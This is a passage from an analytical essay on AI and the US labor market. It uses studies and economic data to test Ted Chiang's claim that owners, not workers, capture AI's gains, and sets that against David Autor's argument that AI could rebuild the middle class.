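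The unemployment rate counts people who have no job and are looking for one. Layoffs raise it quickly. When companies stop hiring but keep their staff, nearly everyone stays employed, and the people hurt are those trying to get hired. They are a small group, as workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the ADP sample. Many of them also find other work. Growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the loss in exposed ones, so the age group's total employment fell by only about 2 percent. A graduate who wanted a marketing job but works in a restaurant counts as employed, and one who goes back to school instead of looking for work doesn't count as unemployed.

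Fortune reports that Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that a general slowdown in hiring explains young people's difficulties in the job market. It must explain some of them, since hiring has slowed for every age group. But it does not easily explain why the same gap appears among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed occupations depend on new entrants about as much as others do.

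AI also arrived when many of the occupations exposed to it were short of staff, so employers could drop vacancies they had been struggling to fill anyway, Fortune (2026) explains. Goldman calculates that occupations with exposure one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) higher have 12 percent fewer job openings relative to their own 2019 level. Office work has about 450,000 fewer openings than in 2019, while jobs that must be done in person, such as health care, food preparation and maintenance, have about 300,000 more. Once the hard-to-fill vacancies are gone, further automation would have to eliminate existing jobs.

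The AI boom is also creating work, mainly on building sites. Goldman estimates that employment in construction related to data centers is 319,000 above trend since 2022. That is more than the 208,000 layoffs it attributes to AI, but the difference isn't AI's net effect on jobs, because the construction figure is an estimate of growth above trend and the layoff figure leaves out everyone a company decided not to hire. The construction jobs end when the buildings are finished, and few will go to laid-off graphic designers. In June Goldman put AI's net effect at a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries, Lichtenberg notes. The bank sees the job losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of technology, and in its August report it called the effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", according to PYMNTS.

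Goldman also doubts that a growing economy is a fair test. Its economist Joseph Briggs looked at the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks, secretaries and machine operators. That share held steady while the economy grew, but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and didn't recover afterward. Lichtenberg reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) that in 25 occupations disrupted by earlier technologies, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. Briggs expects up to 9 percent of workers to lose their jobs to AI eventually, and thinks the next recession would speed this up. His forecast assumes that AI will raise productivity by 15 percent, but the history is a good reason not to take much comfort from 4 percent unemployment.

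## Have the gains gone to owners?

American workers received 49.6 percent of the country's income as wages and benefits in the third quarter of 2026. This puts 2026 on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which they get less than half, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Corporate profits rose about 23 percent in a year. Both results are what one would expect if Chiang was right, but the labor share was falling long before ChatGPT came out, and profits can rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

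### What AI adds to output

The best-known early evidence that AI makes workers more productive is *Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond. They studied 5,179 customer support agents whose company gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that the staged rollout created a natural experiment, since the researchers could compare agents who had the assistant with agents who didn't yet. Those with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour.

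Beginners benefited most from the assistant. With it, they became as capable as experienced agents in three months instead of ten, and fewer of them quit (Autor, 2024, *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of research on generative AI, notes that the most skilled agents gained little. A likely reason is that the assistant had learned the best agents' habits and passed them on to everyone else.

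But *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a more recent field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, reports that AI improved agents' conversations without improving how well they resolved customers' problems, and that it disrupted the work of the top performers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had studied long, complex technical support for business customers, so the 14 percent gain they found may not carry over to other kinds of customer service.

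National productivity figures don't yet show a clear effect from AI. Output per hour was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September, puts average annual growth at 2.1 percent both since 1947 and since late 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. But growth in the business sector slowed from 3 percent in 2024 to 2.2 percent in 2025, while more companies were adopting AI.

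Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, explains the growth in output per hour without AI. Companies hired so fast in 2022 that output per hour fell, and it has been recovering since. In August, its *Q2 productivity and costs release* (2026) listed early effects of AI as one possible cause of the growth, along with greater efficiency and better allocation of existing workers.

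A large gain on one task can barely change a national average. Suppose customer support makes up 2 percent of a country's work, and AI makes it 14 percent more productive. National output per hour then rises by 0.28 percent. If companies take five years to adopt the tool, that is less than 0.06 percent a year, and the growth stops once they all have it. Some of the gain may never appear in measured output. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may not produce anything else in that hour, and a more pleasant support call adds nothing unless the customer pays more for it.

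### Who can end up with the savings

Even where AI saves labor, the owner of the business doesn't necessarily keep the money. For example, a call center might have 100 employees who each cost $40,000 a year. If its clients pay $5 million a year and it has no other costs, it makes a profit of $1 million. If an AI assistant lets 80 people do the work of 100, the company saves $800,000 a year. The table shows four ways it could divide the money, in millions of dollars.

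| Who gets the savings | Clients pay | Payroll | AI supplier gets | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one yet (before AI) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Remaining employees | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Owners | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Clients | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| AI supplier | 5.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Productivity rises by 25 percent in all four cases, so productivity figures can't show who benefited. The labor share can mislead too. When clients get the savings, payroll falls from 80 to 76 percent of the company's income, although its owners earn no more than before. Twenty people lose their jobs in every case, even when the remaining 80 get a raise of $10,000 each. Those 20 might have kept their jobs if lower prices had brought in enough new business.

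Chiang expects owners to get most of the savings. His forecast would also be roughly right if the savings went to AI suppliers, since their shareholders are owners too. It would be wrong if competition forced companies to pass most of the savings on to customers, or if employees could bargain for them.

### A decline that began before AI

The 49.6 percent figure covers the whole economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a narrower measure that leaves out farms, government, nonprofits and households but includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. By that measure, the labor share was 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9 percent in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*.

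Most of that fall came before generative AI could have contributed much to it. The Bureau's figures imply that the labor share was about 56 percent in 2017 and between 54 and 55 percent in early 2024. More than four fifths of the decline since 2000 had happened by early 2024. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and to companies moving well-paid factory jobs overseas. It mentions AI only as a possible recent factor and doesn't estimate the size of its effect.

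The labor share did fall faster in 2026. The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies that it fell by about one percentage point between the first and third quarters. Between 2000 and 2017, a fall of that size took about two years.

To see whether AI caused this, it helps to know what makes the labor share move. It stays the same when hourly pay grows as fast as output per hour and the price of that output combined. In 2025 it nearly did, since hourly pay in the business sector rose 4.5 percent, output per hour rose 2.2 percent and prices rose 2.4 percent. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, pay rose only 3.5 percent and output per hour 2.1 percent, but prices rose 4.7 percent. (The Bureau has since revised its data, and the fall in the labor share now looks somewhat smaller.)

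Productivity growth therefore barely changed, and most of the squeeze came from prices. If companies had begun replacing workers with AI on a large scale, output per hour should have grown faster. AI may still have contributed to the slowdown in pay, because people who worry about being replaced are less likely to demand a raise. Weak hiring of young workers in exposed occupations could also have slowed pay, though those workers are a small part of the total payroll.

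The third quarter looks more like what Chiang predicted. Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, while labor costs per unit of output fell 0.7 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). But quarterly productivity figures are volatile. In 2025, business-sector output per hour grew at annual rates of 4.5 and 5.2 percent in consecutive quarters before growth fell back below 2 percent.

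### Where the profits come from

Owners have clearly done well. Corporate earnings reached an annual rate of $4.42 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, up 23 percent from a year earlier. The economy grew only 6 percent over that year, before adjusting for inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). Estrada (2026) warns in *Record corporate profits* that companies may struggle to keep profits this high.

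Job cuts attributed to AI can explain very little of the rise in corporate earnings. If all of the roughly 214,000 cuts that employers have attributed to AI since 2023 happened, were caused by AI, and saved $150,000 a year each, companies would save about $32 billion a year. Corporate earnings rose by about $830 billion in the past year alone, so three and a half years of AI layoffs would account for about 4 percent of one year's increase. Companies also save money on people they never hire, but those savings would have to be many times larger than the savings from layoffs to explain much of the increase.

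Profits have also risen in too many industries for AI to be the main cause. The economist Dean Baker compares profits in the second quarter of 2026 with those of 2019 in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* (2026). Profits rose by 590 percent in fossil fuels, 292 percent in chemicals (mostly drugs), 303 percent in computers and electronic products, and 270 percent in the information industry, while the economy as a whole grew by 53.5 percent. AI has probably helped the technology industries a great deal, but it can't have done much for oil companies.

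Baker also calculates that after-tax profits rose from 5.8 percent of GDP in 2000 to 10.7 percent at the end of 2024 and 12.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026. About three quarters of the increase came before 2025. The rest came in less than two years and is worth about $3,300 a year per household.

Part of the current boom in profits may come from spending on AI rather than from savings on labor. When a technology company buys $10 billion worth of AI chips, the chip maker counts the sale as revenue immediately, but the buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chips. The two companies' combined profits go up at first, even if the chips haven't replaced any workers. Chiang would still be right that owners are getting richer from AI, but not for the reason he gave.

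The evidence from individual companies doesn't support Chiang much either. Goldman Sachs found that companies announcing layoffs in 2025 had weaker profit growth than their peers. This doesn't show that the cuts failed, since the companies may have cut jobs because they were already in trouble. But it isn't what one would expect if layoffs were driving the boom.

### Cheaper AI and expensive data centers

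AI companies have not been able to keep their prices high. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

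This is the strongest evidence against the idea that owners will keep all the gains. A small law firm or a student can now buy for almost nothing what only a well-funded company could afford two years ago. But customers' total bills can rise even as the price of a given level of ability falls, because many switch to better models as they come out or use AI much more now that it is cheap.

Cheap AI also benefits the owners of businesses that buy it, unless competition forces those businesses to lower their prices. There is little sign of such price cuts in the economy as a whole. Over the year to the second quarter of 2026, businesses' labor costs per unit of output rose by 1.4 percent, while everything else their prices cover, including profits, interest and taxes, rose by 8.8 percent. Competition may still have lowered prices in industries that use a lot of AI, such as translation or illustration,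 but an average for the whole economy would not show this.

The companies paying for the data centers haven't collected the gains in cash yet. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on running and expanding their businesses than they take in. Their money goes to chip makers, power companies, builders and construction workers. Alphabet and Meta own the data centers they build, so negative free cash flow is not the same as a loss. Their shareholders will gain if the data centers turn out to be worth the price. Otherwise, shareholders will have paid for cheap AI that everyone else used. OpenAI's shareholders also carry the risk of the minimum return that OpenAI guaranteed to investors in its consulting business.

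### Could AI rebuild the middle class?

Autor makes the most serious alternative argument to Chiang's. He argues that workers earn more when their expertise is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the controllers earned about four times as much. Becoming a controller takes years of training, while almost anyone can become a crossing guard.

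In his account, computers made expertise more unequal. They took over work that follows explicit rules, such as bookkeeping and typing, which had supported a large middle class. They also gave doctors, lawyers and other professionals quick access to information, which made their judgment more valuable. Many people who would once have worked in offices and factories ended up in low-paid service jobs.

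Autor argued in 2024 that AI could reverse this, because its strengths are the opposite of a traditional computer's. It learns from examples and can support judgment that used to require an elite expert, but it doesn't follow rules reliably. His model is the nurse practitioner, a nurse with extra training who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do. The number of nurse practitioners in the US nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary was $125,900. He thinks AI could help many more people without elite degrees do work of this kind in medicine, law, software and education, which would raise their pay and make these services cheaper for everyone else.

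The customer support study fits the first half of Autor's argument, since beginners gained most. Noy and Zhang, whose 2023 experiment he describes, found the same in professional writing, where ChatGPT brought the weakest writers up to about the level of the typical writer without it. But better work doesn't guarantee better pay, because by Autor's own reasoning a skill is worth less when more people have it. If after three months a beginner with an AI assistant is as good as an experienced agent, a company has less reason to pay extra for experience and may also need fewer beginners.

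So far, the job market looks more like Chiang's forecast on this point. Employers have been hiring fewer young people in the occupations where AI can do the most. If AI made beginners much more valuable, employers should be competing to hire them. The Danish chatbot users who moved into better-paid occupations fit that argument better, but there were few of them. The falling labor share also counts against it, though the share has fallen mostly for reasons other than AI.

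This doesn't refute Autor, who calls his argument "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable." The job of nurse practitioner took more than new technology. Nurses and doctors also had to set up training programs and certification, then fight the American Medical Association to change the rules on who may treat patients. Someone would have to do the same for, say, a paralegal who wants to use AI to give legal advice.

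Autor and Chiang therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both think that laws and incentives decide who benefits from a technology, and Autor warns that if AI makes expertise worthless, most wealth will go to the people who own it. They differ over what AI can do for workers if the rules are good. Chiang finds it hard to see how it would help them at all, while Autor describes how it could and gives an example of a profession that has done something similar.

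### Pay without redistribution

Chiang's last claim is that ordinary living standards won't rise along with AI unless government redistributes the gains. US policy has not moved toward redistribution. In July 2025 Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which extended the 2017 tax cuts and reduced spending on Medicaid and food assistance. It also gave some workers temporary tax breaks on tips and overtime. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law overall would leave the poorest tenth of households worse off and the richest tenth better off.

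After inflation, average hourly pay and benefits in the business sector grew by 2.4 percent in 2024 and 1.7 percent in 2025, then fell by 0.3 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026. From early 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, real pay and benefits per hour rose by about 2 percent in total, while output per hour rose by about 5 percent.

This partly supports Chiang. Workers' pay rose without much help from government, which is more than he expected, but less than half as fast as their output. These figures are averages, which a few very well-paid people can pull up, so the typical worker may have done worse. Real pay suffered in 2026 mostly because prices rose, so it might recover when inflation slows, with or without AI.

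A few years are probably too short to settle the matter. Autor writes that during the Industrial Revolution, productivity surged for five decades before working-class living standards began to rise. The Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, lived through the beginning of that period. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) argues that they objected to a few business owners using technology to take control of their livelihoods, not to technology itself. It says the important policy questions about AI are also about who benefits, and calls for strong protections for workers in industries that AI disrupts.
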